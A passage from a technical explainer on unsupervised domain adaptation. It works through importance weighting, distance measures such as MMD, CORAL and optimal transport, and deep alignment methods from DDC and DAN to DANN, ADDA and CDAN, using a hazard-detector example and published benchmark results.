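Another approach when the target has no labels is to remove image details irrelevant to the label before comparing the domains. Suppose a logo appears on 10% of source images and 70% of city images, regardless of the lighting or whether there is a hazard. The full importance weight multiplies a factor for lighting by a factor for the logo, so a night image with a logo gets $7 \times 7 = 49$. The irrelevant logo raises the average squared weight from 5 to 25 and reduces the effective sample size from 200 to 40. Averaging the weights over night images with and without logos gives $0.9 \times \frac{7}{3} + 0.1 \times 49 = 7$, and the effective sample size returns to 200.

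Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, build a method on this averaging. It first learns a low-dimensional representation $R(x)$ from labelled source examples, using an objective that rewards statistical dependence between $R(x)$ and the label. It then trains a domain classifier on $R(x)$ and converts the classifier's output to weights. Finally, it trains a predictor on the weighted source representations. The theoretical version uses separate data for each of these three stages. Unlike alignment methods, this method lets the two domains keep different feature distributions and corrects for the difference with weights.

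The weight in the learned space is $w_R(R(x)) = \mathbb{E}_S[w(x) \mid R(x)]$, the average of the original weights over all inputs with the same representation. If $R$ is sufficient, meaning that $R(x)$ keeps all the image's information about the label, averaging the weights leaves the target risk unchanged and can only reduce the variance.

It also makes the ratio easier to estimate. Let the inputs have $D$ dimensions and the representation $d$, and let $\beta$ measure the smoothness of the functions to be learned, taken as equal for all of them. With $n$ labelled examples and a comparable number for the domain classifier, Jiao and colleagues bound the excess target risk, up to logarithmic factors, by

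$$n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)} \ \text{ with latent weights}, \qquad n^{-\beta/(2\beta+D)} \ \text{ with weights from the original inputs}.$$

For $\beta = 2$, $d = 4$, $D = 100$ and 10,000 examples, these are 0.10 and 0.84, ignoring constants. Using the representation only for prediction does not improve the exponent in this case, because the ratio must still be estimated in 100 dimensions.

These rates assume that the learned representation is exactly sufficient. If it is estimated from data with some error, the bound in the paper gains a term whose exponent still depends on $D$, so in general part of the difficulty of high dimension moves to the first stage. Jiao and colleagues avoid this difficulty in a toy model where one unknown coordinate determines the label probability. $R$ only has to pick out that coordinate, and a number of extra labels that grows with $\log n$ is enough to do so. In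 the same model, with the best constant prediction as the benchmark, each irrelevant coordinate that shifts by $\tau$ multiplies the leading error term of ordinary weighting by $1 + \tau^2/3$. Twenty such coordinates with $\tau = 0.9$ would multiply it by about 119, while the error with latent weights would not change.

Jiao and colleagues compared four variants on two synthetic and four real datasets. The figures are percentages of correct predictions on the target.

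| Dataset | Learned features, latent weights | Learned features, input-space weights | Learned features, no weights | No learned features, input-space weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 97.0 | 96.4 | 95.2 | 95.7 |
| Moon | 91.1 | 81.6 | 84.8 | 71.7 |
| Blood | 74.4 | 66.0 | 63.0 | 50.6 |
| Breast cancer | 92.2 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 89.1 |
| Haberman | 70.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Office-Caltech | 68.9 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 37.0 |

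Latent-space weights performed best every time, though sometimes by a small margin, and on Moon the input-space weights did worse than no weights. Learning features mattered more than weighting on several datasets, most clearly on Office-Caltech, a set of object photographs from four origins. The experiments also flattened the weights, which the theory does not do, so they test a more cautious method than the one the theoretical rates apply to.

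On Office-Caltech, the results of latent weighting depended heavily on whether the network was pretrained. With randomly initialised networks and three of the four origins as sources, it reached 76.6% on the Amazon images, compared with 59.2% for source-only training, and it also beat source-only training on the other three targets. With a network pretrained on ImageNet, it reached 85.9% on Amazon, compared with 95.8% for source-only training. In this pretrained setting, latent weighting fell below all ten baselines on three of the four targets, trailing source-only training by about 10, 11 and 17 points. The weights may not be the cause, since these experiments compare whole training pipelines and the method's first stage also retrains the features.

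## How can source and target be mapped into the same feature space?

Reweighting cannot make the source match the city's footage if every city image has a logo that no source image has. Mapping-based methods can solve this problem if they find features that the logo doesn't affect, so that the classifier receives similar inputs from both domains.

### Why a smaller gap should mean a smaller error

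Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the inequality that usually justifies this. For any classifier $h$ from a class $\mathcal{H}$ of two-label classifiers,

$$\text{err}_T(h) \le \text{err}_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + e^*.$$

Here $\text{err}_S(h)$ and $\text{err}_T(h)$ are the error rates of $h$ on source and target. The term $e^*$ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves. If no classifier does well on both domains, $e^*$ is large, and good results on the source promise nothing about the target. The distance between the domains is

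$$d(S,T) = 2 \sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left| P_S\big(h(x) \ne h'(x)\big) - P_T\big(h(x) \ne h'(x)\big) \right|.$$

The distance is based on the pair of classifiers whose rate of disagreement differs most between the two domains, and it ranges from 0 to 2. A stricter distance could compare the domains on every possible region of inputs, but it would be larger than necessary and impossible to estimate accurately from finite samples.

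To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $e^*$. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree, so $\text{err}_T(h) \le \text{err}_T(h^*) + P_T(h \ne h^*)$. By the definition of the distance, $P_T(h \ne h^*)$ exceeds $P_S(h \ne h^*)$ by at most $\frac{1}{2}d$. On the source, $h$ and $h^*$ can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so $P_S(h \ne h^*) \le \text{err}_S(h) + \text{err}_S(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

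The distance can be estimated without labels, by training a classifier to tell source images from target images. If the best such classifier has an average error of $\epsilon$ over the two domains, the distance is $2(1 - 2\epsilon)$. Suppose that the hazard detector's domains differ only in their mix of day and night. Guessing "city" for every night image is wrong for 10% of source images and 30% of city images, so $\epsilon$ is 20% and the distance is 1.2. (Strictly, the search should cover every region where two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ can disagree. That is computationally intractable, so researchers train an ordinary classifier and use its error as a proxy.)

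The bound is weak as a numerical guarantee. If some pair of classifiers disagrees exactly on the night images, the bound limits the detector's error in the city to 3.8% + 60% + $e^*$, while the true error is 14.6%. Estimating the distance from samples adds another term, which grows with the complexity of $\mathcal{H}$. For a class with a VC dimension of 100 (a standard measure of complexity, and tiny by the standards of deep networks) and 10,000 unlabelled images per domain, this term alone is about 1.8, larger than any possible error rate. The bound is therefore more useful as a guide to what to reduce. *Domain Adaptation: Learning Bounds and Algorithms* extends the distance to other loss functions, so that it applies to predicting numbers as well as classes.

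Ordinary training does not shrink this distance by itself. Long, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, found that source and target were easier to tell apart from a deep network's features than from raw inputs, apparently because features that separate classes well also separate domains well. *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks* (2015) reports results for Amazon product photos and webcam pictures. A domain classifier was 99% accurate on a standard network's features (a distance of 1.96) and 56% accurate on features trained to confuse the domains (a distance of 0.24).

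Training a network can lower both the source error and the distance without target labels. Measuring $e^*$ requires those labels, and $e^*$ may rise as the features change.

### Measuring the gap between two batches

A domain classifier is awkward to use in a training loss because it goes out of date whenever the features change. Adversarial methods therefore keep retraining it, whereas a fixed formula requires only a batch of features from each domain.

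The most common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy, which kernel mean matching used to set weights. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest difference between a function's averages in the two domains, over all functions of limited size in the space that a kernel generates. For source features $s_i$ and target features $t_j$, its square is

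$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n_S^2}\sum_{i,i'} k(s_i,s_{i'}) + \frac{1}{n_T^2}\sum_{j,j'} k(t_j,t_{j'}) - \frac{2}{n_S n_T}\sum_{i,j} k(s_i,t_j).$$

This is the average similarity within the source, plus the average similarity within the target, minus twice the average similarity between them.

Suppose the network has a single feature, with values −1 and 1 in the source and −3 and 3 in the target. With the linear kernel $k(x,x') = xx'$, the squared MMD is just the squared difference between the means. Both means are 0, so the distance is 0, although the target is three times as spread out. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, $k(x,x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$, the three terms are

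$$0.568 + 0.500 - 0.136 = 0.93.$$

For the Gaussian kernel, the MMD between two full distributions is zero only if they are identical.

Correlation alignment, or CORAL, compares covariances. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, define the loss for $d$ features as

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\|C_S - C_T\|_F^2,$$

where $C_S$ and $C_T$ are the covariance matrices and the norm adds up the squared differences between their entries. In the example the population variances are 1 and 9, so the loss is $(1-9)^2/4 = 16$. (Sun and Saenko divide by $n-1$ instead of $n$, which doubles both variances when there are only two examples.)

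Optimal transport matches points instead of summary statistics. It treats the source features as piles of earth and looks for the cheapest way to move them onto the target features. Courty, Flamary and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Transport for Domain Adaptation*, write this as

$$\min_{\gamma \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij}\,\|s_i - t_j\|^2,$$

where $\gamma_{ij}$ is the mass that moves from $s_i$ to $t_j$. Each source point must send out all its mass, and each target point must receive its full share. Moving −1 to −3 and 1 to 3 costs 4 on average. Crossing over, from −1 to 3 and from 1 to −3, costs 16. The squared transport distance is therefore 4.

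The next table compares the four measures when the source features are always −1 and 1.

| Target features | MMD², linear kernel | CORAL loss | MMD², Gaussian kernel | Squared transport distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 and 3 | 0 | 16 | 0.93 | 4 |
| 9 and 11 | 100 | 0 | 1.14 | 100 |
| −2 (one eighth), 0 (three quarters), 2 (one eighth) | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 1 |

The linear kernel detects only a shift in the mean, and CORAL detects only a change in spread or correlation. Both give zero in the last row, where the source and target have the same mean and variance but different shapes. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges this limit but says the method works fairly well in practice. The Gaussian kernel detects all three differences, but it saturates. Moving the target from 10 units away to 100 would leave its value at 1.14, while the transport distance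 would rise from 100 to 10,000. None of the four measures uses target labels, so swapping the classes in the target doesn't change their values.

The MMD depends heavily on the width of the Gaussian kernel, so its size means little unless the kernel is known. With the target again at −3 and 3 and a width of 0.1, points two units apart count as completely different. The squared MMD is then 1.00 and hardly changes if the target features move a little, so training gets no signal about which way to move them. With a width of 10, all the points look alike, and the squared MMD is 0.004. A common rule sets the width to the median distance between examples, which is 3 here and gives a squared MMD of 0.26. At that width, moving the target features inward lowers the squared MMD about as fast as it does at width 1.

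### One step of training

Deep alignment methods add the distance to the usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}}(\text{source batch}) + \lambda\,\text{MMD}^2(\text{source features}, \text{target features}).$$

In each training step, a batch of labelled source images and a batch of unlabelled target images go through the same feature extractor. The classifier predicts labels for the source features, which gives the classification loss. Applying the kernel to all pairs of features gives the MMD. Training then adjusts the network's weights to lower the sum of the classification loss and the MMD term, which is scaled by $\lambda$.

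Suppose the extractor computes one feature, $z = a + wb$, from two measurements. The first, $a$, describes shape and is 1 for a hazard and −1 for clear road. The second, $b$, describes headlight reflections and is always 0 in the source, but in the city it is 2 for a hazard and −2 for clear road. With $w = 1$, the source features are −1 and 1 and the target features are −3 and 3, as before.

The classification loss does not depend on $w$, because $b$ is 0 in every source image, but the squared MMD does, with a slope of 0.54. With $\lambda = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.1, one step lowers $w$ to 0.946. The target features move to −2.89 and 2.89, and the squared MMD falls from 0.93 to 0.90. Repeated steps bring $w$ to 0, where reflections no longer affect the features and the domains coincide.

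A classifier that flags every point with a positive feature already classified all four points correctly, so here alignment lowers the distance without improving accuracy. The squared MMD is also zero at $w = -1$, where every hazard in the city is mapped to the feature value for clear road.

### From a projection to deep networks

The idea predates its use in deep networks. In *Domain Adaptation via Transfer Component Analysis*, Pan, Tsang and colleagues (2011) looked for a projection of the data, in a kernel's feature space, that makes the MMD small. In their two-dimensional example, one direction separates the classes but shifts between domains, while the other is noise with the same distribution in both. Minimising the MMD alone selects the noise, so transfer component analysis (TCA) also requires the projected data to keep their variance.

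Pan and colleagues tested TCA on sorting newsgroup posts into broad topics, where source and target came from different subtopics. For recreation against talk, a linear classifier on the original word features got 72.3% of target posts right, kernel mean matching 72.9%, and TCA with ten components 87.7%. But kernel principal component analysis, which reduces the number of dimensions without comparing the domains, reached 88.3%, so TCA's gain there cannot be attributed to alignment. For recreation against science, kernel principal component analysis got 68.6%, the classifier on the original features 75.9%, and TCA 82.8%.

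Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2014) added the MMD to the training of a deep network in *Deep Domain Confusion* (DDC). DDC starts from AlexNet, an image network with five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, pretrained on ImageNet. It adds a narrow layer near the end and penalises the MMD there, comparing only the means of the source and target features. They set the penalty's weight, $\lambda$, to 0.25, noting that a low value has no effect and a high one pulls all the points together until the features are useless.

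They also used the MMD to choose the new layer's position and width. This led them to the best of the three candidate positions, after the seventh layer, and to a width of 256 units, which was reasonable but did not give the highest test accuracy. Comparing layers by MMD needs some care, because halving every feature cuts a linear-kernel squared MMD to a quarter without bringing source and target into closer alignment.

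The test was Office-31, which has 4,652 pictures of 31 kinds of office object from Amazon, a digital SLR camera and a webcam. DDC reached 59.4% accuracy from Amazon to webcam without target labels, compared with 52.2% for the best earlier result in the comparison. Much of that gain seems to have come from fine-tuning the network rather than from the MMD. In tests by Long, Cao and colleagues, AlexNet fine-tuned on all the source images with no adaptation reached 61.6% on the same task, and DDC reached 61.8%.

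The deep adaptation network (DAN) differs from DDC in two ways. It penalises the MMD in all three fully connected layers, on the grounds that features become more specific to their training data towards the end of a network. It also replaces the single kernel with 33 Gaussian kernels, with bandwidths from 1/256 to 256 times the median, and weights them to make the difference between domains as easy to detect as possible. Average accuracy over the six Office-31 transfer tasks was 70.1% with source-only training, 71.1% or 71.3% with several kernels on a single layer (depending on the layer), 71.5% with one kernel on three layers, and 72.9% with the full method.

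DAN also estimates the distance differently. The double sums in the MMD formula compare all pairs, so the computation grows with the square of the number of examples. DAN instead splits each batch into groups of four, two from each domain, and averages a small calculation over the groups. This takes less computation and avoids a bias in the full formula, which compares every example with itself and so inflates the result in small batches. If both domains consisted of −1 and 1 in equal parts, the full formula would still give an average squared MMD of 0.22 for batches of four random examples and 0.009 for batches of 100. This excess shrinks as the features move closer together, so minimizing it slightly encourages them to collapse. The grouped estimate is noisier, though, because it ignores most of the pairs.

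Researchers are still studying the problem of small batches. *Order Matters* (2026) keeps the MMD and CORAL losses unchanged and chooses which examples go into each batch, so that the distance computed on each batch is closer to the true distance.

With CORAL, a layer with more features needs a larger batch to estimate its covariance matrix. Sun and Saenko applied the loss to AlexNet's last layer, which has 31 outputs for the 31 classes, in batches of 128. A covariance matrix for 31 features has 496 distinct entries. The previous layer has 4,096 features, so its matrix has over eight million, and 128 examples would estimate it very poorly. They set the CORAL loss's weight $\lambda$ so that this loss and the classification loss were about equal at the end of training. Without the CORAL loss, the measured distance between the domains grew to at least 100 times what it was with the loss.

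Deep CORAL averaged 72.1% on Office-31, compared with 70.1% for source-only training and 71.3% for DAN restricted to the last layer. The full version of DAN had a previously reported average of 72.9%.

*Deep Transfer Learning with Joint Adaptation Networks* (Long, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) replaced the separate penalties with one that covers several layers. In a joint adaptation network (JAN), the similarity of two images is the product of their similarities in each layer. If two images have a similarity of 0.9 in their features but 0.1 in the network's predictions, their joint similarity is 0.09. The method uses predictions in place of the missing labels to align inputs and labels together.

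That claim is too strong. Both domains use the same weights to compute the later layers from the earlier ones, so if the earliest aligned layer matches perfectly, the joint distribution matches too, whatever the true target labels are. While the match is imperfect, the product probably gives more weight to the differences that affect predictions.

The gains were still larger than those of any earlier MMD method. The table gives average accuracy (%) on Office-31 for networks based on AlexNet and on ResNet-50, a much deeper network also pretrained on ImageNet.

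| Method | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only training | 70.1 | 76.1 |
| TCA on the network's features | 68.8 | 77.6 |
| DDC | 70.6 | 78.3 |
| Deep CORAL | 72.1 | not tested |
| DAN | 72.9 | 80.4 |
| JAN | 76.0 | 84.3 |

Most of the improvement came from the harder tasks. With ResNet-50, JAN raised accuracy from 68.4% to 85.4% on the Amazon-to-webcam task, but only from 96.7% to 97.4% on the SLR-to-webcam task, where the pictures were already similar. Replacing AlexNet with ResNet-50, without any adaptation, added 6 points, as much as JAN added to AlexNet.

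### Moving labelled examples onto the target

An optimal transport plan can map source examples into the target domain as well as measure a distance. Courty, Flamary and colleagues move each source example to the average position of the target points that receive its mass, keep its label, and train a classifier on the moved examples. In the running example, the clear image at −1 moves to −3 and the hazard at 1 moves to 3.

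Optimal transport provably recovers the exact correspondence between source and target points if the target is a copy of the source under a map $x \mapsto Ax + b$ with $A$ symmetric and positive definite, all points have equal weight, and the cost is squared distance. Tripling every feature satisfies the condition on $A$, but multiplying by −3 does not, and the minimum-cost plan then gives every point the wrong label. The theorem doesn't cover rotations either. On a toy problem with two interlocking half-moons, an ordinary classifier had an error of 24% when the target was rotated by 30 degrees, and transport cut this to 6.5%. At 90 degrees, transport cut the error from 83% to 51%.

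The method also assumes that class proportions are equal in both domains, although its inventors say that small deviations do little harm. Large deviations do more. Suppose half of the source images show hazards but 80% of the city's do, so that 80% of the target mass lies at 3 and 20% at −3. To match this, 60% of the clear source images have to move to 3, among the hazards.

Courty, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation*, added labels to the transport cost, so that the cost of moving a source example to a target example is higher if the current classifier's prediction for the target example differs from the source label. They showed that minimising this cost over both the transport plan and the classifier minimises a bound on the target error.

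The plan was still hard to use for images because it has an entry for every pair of examples, and because distances between raw pixels poorly reflect differences in content. *DeepJDOT* (Damodaran, Kellenberger and colleagues, 2018) dealt with both problems by computing a small plan for each batch from a deep layer's features. Each step finds the optimal plan with the network fixed, then updates the network with the plan fixed. The update draws matched features together and pushes the prediction for each target image towards the label of its match. Small batches can force bad matches. If a source batch has more hazards than the target batch, some hazards have to be matched with clear images. The paper used batches of 500 per domain for digits, balanced by class in the source, and over 3,000 for larger images.

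The comparison covers four pairs of digit datasets. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs, and MNIST-M puts the MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds. The figures are target accuracies in percent.

| Method | MNIST to USPS | USPS to MNIST | SVHN to MNIST | MNIST to MNIST-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only training | 94.8 | 59.6 | 60.7 | 60.8 |
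| MMD | 88.5 | 73.5 | 64.8 | 72.5 |
| Deep CORAL | 89.3 | 91.5 | 59.6 | 66.5 |
| Transport between raw images | 93.6 | 90.5 | 67.6 | 66.7 |
| DeepJDOT | 95.7 | 96.4 | 96.7 | 92.4 |
| Training on labelled target data | 95.8 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 96.8 |

From MNIST to USPS, source-only training already did nearly as well as training on the target, and MMD and CORAL each caused negative transfer, lowering accuracy by 5 or 6 points. Damodaran and colleagues ran these baselines themselves, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. From SVHN to MNIST, transport between deep features reached 96.7% accuracy, compared with 67.6% between raw images. Removing the label term from the transport cost lowered accuracy on MNIST-M from 92.4% to 82.3%.

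DeepJDOT also had drawbacks. After adapting from SVHN to MNIST, the network classified only 75.7% of SVHN digits correctly. On VisDA-2017, where the source images are computer renderings of objects and the target images are photographs, average accuracy rose from 28.0% to 66.9%, but accuracy on cars fell from 94.7% to 87.3%.

### Uses in 2026

These losses are still used a decade later, mostly as components of methods in specialised fields. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026) applies DAN's approach to radiation spectra, with the same joint loss as above. *HaloFlow II* (2026) estimates the mass of the dark-matter halo around a galaxy. Its network learns from simulations based on different models of galaxy formation, and may learn the quirks of one of them. An MMD penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ aligns 32 features across two source simulations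 and a third that serves as the target.

*Towards Robust Deep Learning-based Rumex Obtusifolius Detection from Drone Images* (2026) addresses weed detection in farmland and matches both means and covariances, since matching only one can leave differences in the other. *AdaptMIL* (2026) studies alignment in pathology, where one label covers a whole slide of many small image patches. The network has to combine the patches before making a prediction, and the paper examines how this step interacts with alignment.

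Newer systems often treat the MMD as a coarse first stage. *UF-AMA* (2026), which recognises emotions across domains, uses a multi-kernel MMD in this way. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) combines the MMD with adversarial training to transfer a fault detector from one machine to another. It then adds a further loss because both kinds of alignment act only on the overall distribution of features. The classifier still learns only from source labels, so alignment alone does not adjust its decision boundary to what is normal on the new machine.

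## How does training against a domain classifier align features?

The MMD compares source and target through a kernel chosen before training. Adversarial alignment replaces that fixed comparison with a domain discriminator trained alongside the feature extractor. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) published the version that most later methods build on in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) tested it more widely in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, under the name domain-adversarial neural network (DANN).

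### Three parts and one objective

A DANN has three parts. The feature extractor, with weights $\theta_f$, turns an image into a feature vector. From that vector, the label classifier ($\theta_y$) predicts "hazard" or "clear", and the domain discriminator ($\theta_d$) predicts whether the image came from the source or the city. Only the source images have hazard labels, so they alone supply the label loss $L_y$. Both domains supply the domain loss $L_d$, because the developers know where every image came from. Training looks for

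$$\min_{\theta_f,\,\theta_y}\ \max_{\theta_d}\ \ L_y(\theta_f,\theta_y) - \lambda\,L_d(\theta_f,\theta_d).$$

Because $L_d$ has a minus sign, the discriminator maximises this expression by reducing its own loss. The feature extractor minimises it by lowering the label loss and raising the domain loss, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the domain loss relative to the label loss. The solution is a saddle point, where neither side can improve its objective by changing only its own weights. The final model keeps the feature extractor and label predictor and drops the discriminator.

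The justification is the Ben-David bound, since the discriminator's error rate gives an estimate of the distance between domains.

### The gradient reversal layer

Training has to adjust the discriminator's weights to lower $L_d$ and the feature extractor's weights to raise it, but standard training software lowers one loss for all weights. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this by putting a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the discriminator. The layer has no weights, leaves features unchanged in the forward pass, and multiplies gradients by $-\lambda$ in the backward pass.

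A gradient is the rate at which a loss changes as a weight increases, and training moves each weight against its gradient. For one weight in the feature extractor, with $\lambda = 0.5$, a training step might go as follows:

1. A batch of source and city images passes through the extractor. The label classifier predicts labels for the source half, and the discriminator predicts a domain for every image.
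2. The label loss sends back a gradient of 0.4 for this weight.
3. The domain loss would send back 0.3, but the reversal layer turns this into $-0.5 \times 0.3 = -0.15$.
4. The two add up to $0.4 - 0.15 = 0.25$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight falls by 0.025.

Without the reversal, the gradients would add up to 0.55 or more, and the extractor would help the discriminator separate the domains. The discriminator comes after the reversal layer, so its weights receive ordinary gradients and it keeps learning to separate the domains.

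Gradient reversal does not guarantee that each step raises the domain loss. In this example, lowering the weight reduces both losses, and the label gradient is larger than the domain gradient. The step therefore still lowers the domain loss by about $0.3 \times 0.025 = 0.0075$, compared with 0.012 if the label loss acted alone. The weight would increase only if $\lambda$ were above $0.4/0.3$, or about 1.33.

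### What a domain loss of 0.693 means

A discriminator that gives every image a 50% probability of coming from the city has a cross-entropy loss of $-\ln 0.5 = 0.693$. A domain loss near 0.693 shows that the current discriminator's probabilities are no better, on average, than a constant guess of 50%. Ganin and Lempitsky point out that the loss measures the gap between domains only if the discriminator is the best possible one for the current features. A loss near 0.693 is therefore not enough to show that the features are aligned, although people who train these networks often take it as a sign of success.

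Suppose the features still record whether an image shows day or night, and that 10% of source images and 70% of city images were taken at night. The best discriminator then has a loss of 0.488. A loss of 0.693 on those features would mean the discriminator had not yet learned to use the lighting.

A discriminator may also be too simple to find the difference, however long it trains. In the example from the previous section, the source features are −1 and 1 and the target features are −3 and 3. A logistic discriminator, which computes one weighted sum and converts it to a probability, cannot reduce its loss below 0.693 here. If it assigns high values to the target, it gives −3 a high probability of being source, and if it assigns low values to the target, it makes the same error at 3. Its loss is lowest when it gives the feature zero weight, and the extractor then receives no training signal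 from it. A discriminator with a hidden layer could separate the domains perfectly by learning that target features lie further from zero.

Overconfidence can hide a difference between the domains too. A discriminator that always assigns 90% probability to its chosen domain and is right about 73% of the time also has a loss of about 0.693.

A practical check is to freeze the features, train a new and larger discriminator on them from scratch, and measure its loss on held-out images. If the loss falls well below 0.693, the features still differ between domains. Even if the features match perfectly overall, the classes may not match across domains.

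Ganin and colleagues say that, in theory, the discriminator should be able to represent every function that the label classifier can. In the earlier paper, Ganin and Lempitsky say it should also be able to represent the regions where two label classifiers disagree, because the bound concerns those regions. For example, if one classifier flags features above −2 and another flags features above 2, they disagree exactly between −2 and 2, where all the source features lie and none of the target ones. Ganin and Lempitsky suggest that a discriminator could represent such regions if it consisted of two copies of the label classifier, joined by a small network that detects disagreement. Their experiments mostly used a plain network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, which they call a somewhat arbitrary choice.

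### Keeping the two sides in balance

An untrained discriminator sends back gradients that are mostly noise. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore start with $\lambda$ at 0 and raise it towards 1:

$$\lambda_p = \frac{2}{1+e^{-10p}} - 1,$$

where $p$ is the fraction of training completed. This gives 0.46 after a tenth of the training, 0.85 after a quarter and 0.99 at the halfway point. They did not tune the constant 10. The schedule applies only to the feature extractor. The discriminator learns at full speed from the start, so its gradients should be informative by the time they count for much.

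A discriminator that is too good causes a different problem. If it is 99% sure that a city image comes from the city, the gradient of its loss with respect to its output score is only 0.01, so the extractor gets its weakest signal when the domains are furthest apart. One remedy is to swap the domain labels when updating the extractor, which trains it to make the discriminator classify the city image as a source image. The gradient becomes 0.99 and still points in the right direction. The method comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which an image generator trains against a classifier that tells its images from real ones. Ganin and Lempitsky tried swapping the labels and found no significant improvement.

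A single outlier can also disrupt training by producing a very large domain gradient. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), a paper on speech synthesis, describes this problem and earlier work that capped the gradient. If the domain gradient in the numerical example were 30 instead of 0.3, the combined gradient would be $0.4 - 15 = -14.6$, and one odd image would undo many ordinary steps. Capping the domain gradient at 1 would make the combined gradient −0.1.

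A deeper source of instability is that the two sides respond to each other. Gradient descent with the reversal layer does not always converge to a saddle point, although Ganin and colleagues say that it does. In the simplest such contest, one side changes $f$ to lower the product $f \times d$ and the other changes $d$ to raise it, and the saddle point is where both are zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, each pair of simultaneous steps moves the two numbers around that point and slightly outward, and after 1,000 steps they are about 145 times as far from it as at the start. With a learning rate of 0.01 and ten times as many steps, the distance grows only by a factor of 1.6. This is one reason to reduce the learning rate during training, as Ganin and Lempitsky did in most of their experiments.

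The learning rate also matters in practice. In *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification*, Chaddad, Wu and colleagues (2025) reran DANN with a decaying learning rate on ResNet-50. Average accuracy on Office-31 was 85.0%, compared with a previously published 82.2%. On Office-Home, which has 65 classes of everyday objects, it was 63.1% instead of 57.6%. They attribute the gains to the learning-rate schedule and advise checking the training procedure before switching methods. These gains are as large as many of the differences between published methods.

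### The original experiments

Ganin and colleagues tested DANN on digits and traffic signs. They trained each network on batches of 128 images, half from each domain. The synthetic numbers are about 500,000 images that they generated from Windows fonts, and the synthetic signs are 100,000 images of 43 kinds of traffic sign. GTSRB contains photographs of real signs. The last column gives the share of the gap between source-only and target-trained accuracy that DANN closed.

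| Source to target | Source-only (%) | DANN (%) | Trained on target labels (%) | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 52.3 | 76.7 | 96.0 | 56 |
| Synthetic numbers to SVHN | 86.7 | 91.1 | 92.2 | 80 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 54.9 | 73.9 | 99.4 | 43 |
| Synthetic signs to GTSRB | 79.0 | 88.7 | 99.8 | 46 |

The method improved accuracy on all four pairs but came close to target-trained accuracy on only one, where the source-only network was already good. The exact gains are uncertain because the 2014 paper reports different results for the same experiments. In that paper, accuracy from SVHN to MNIST rose from 59.2% to 71.1%, a gain of 12 points, compared with 19 in the later paper. Its source-only network for traffic signs scored 74.0%, five points lower than in the later paper.

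DANN failed to adapt from MNIST to SVHN. A network trained only on MNIST classified about 25% of the SVHN house numbers correctly, and adaptation did not improve on that. MNIST digits are plain and uniform, while SVHN digits vary in colour, font and background. Ganin and colleagues found that the two domains were far apart in the features of a network trained on MNIST, whereas they were already mixed in the features of one trained on SVHN. Alignment probably needs to start with most target images nearer to the right class than to the wrong ones. When three in four are misclassified at the start, there is no particular reason why making the two distributions overlap would place an SVHN 7 among the MNIST 7s.

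On the Office-31 transfer from Amazon to webcam, DANN outperformed DDC and DAN, which both minimise a fixed distance between domains. DANN reached 73.0% accuracy, compared with 61.8% for DDC, 68.5% for DAN and 64.2% for source-only training. DANN used the same AlexNet architecture as DDC.

The gains on text were small. Ganin and colleagues classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, transferring between books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. Over the twelve transfers, a small network averaged 76.1% accuracy without the discriminator and 76.3% with it. Features from denoising autoencoders, which are networks trained to restore corrupted inputs, raised the average to 80.3%, and adding the discriminator raised it to 81.3%. The autoencoder features helped far more than alignment even though they made the domains easier to tell apart than the raw word counts did, which is odd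 given the theory.

### What the main variants change

*Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (2017), or ADDA, gives each domain its own feature extractor. It first trains a source extractor and a label classifier on labelled source images. It then freezes the source extractor, copies it to initialize a target extractor, and trains the copy against a discriminator, using the swapped-label loss from GANs, until its features on target images resemble source features. After training, the source classifier labels target images using the target extractor's features. Source accuracy cannot fall because the source extractor and classifier stay fixed after the first stage.

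ADDA's weakness is that no label loss acts on the target extractor. In the running example, a target extractor that reversed the sign of the shape measurement and ignored reflections would match the source distribution perfectly but misclassify every image. Only the extractor's initial weights keep it from doing so. On transfers between MNIST and USPS, ADDA matched CoGAN, a more complicated method that also generates images. In the ADDA experiments, CoGAN did not converge on SVHN and MNIST. Those experiments tested ADDA from SVHN to MNIST but not from MNIST to SVHN, where DANN had failed.

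Conditional adversarial domain adaptation (CDAN) addresses an objection described by Zhang and Gao, that a single discriminator compares two whole domains without distinguishing the separate clusters inside them. CDAN multiplies each feature by each predicted class probability and gives the products to the discriminator. If an image has a feature value of 2, and the label classifier gives it a 90% probability of being a hazard, the discriminator receives 1.8 in the hazard slot and 0.2 in the clear slot. It can then detect differences between the city's likely hazards and the source's, even if the two domains look alike overall. With 256 features and 31 classes, the discriminator receives 7,936 numbers. CDAN uses random projections to shrink this input when it gets too large.

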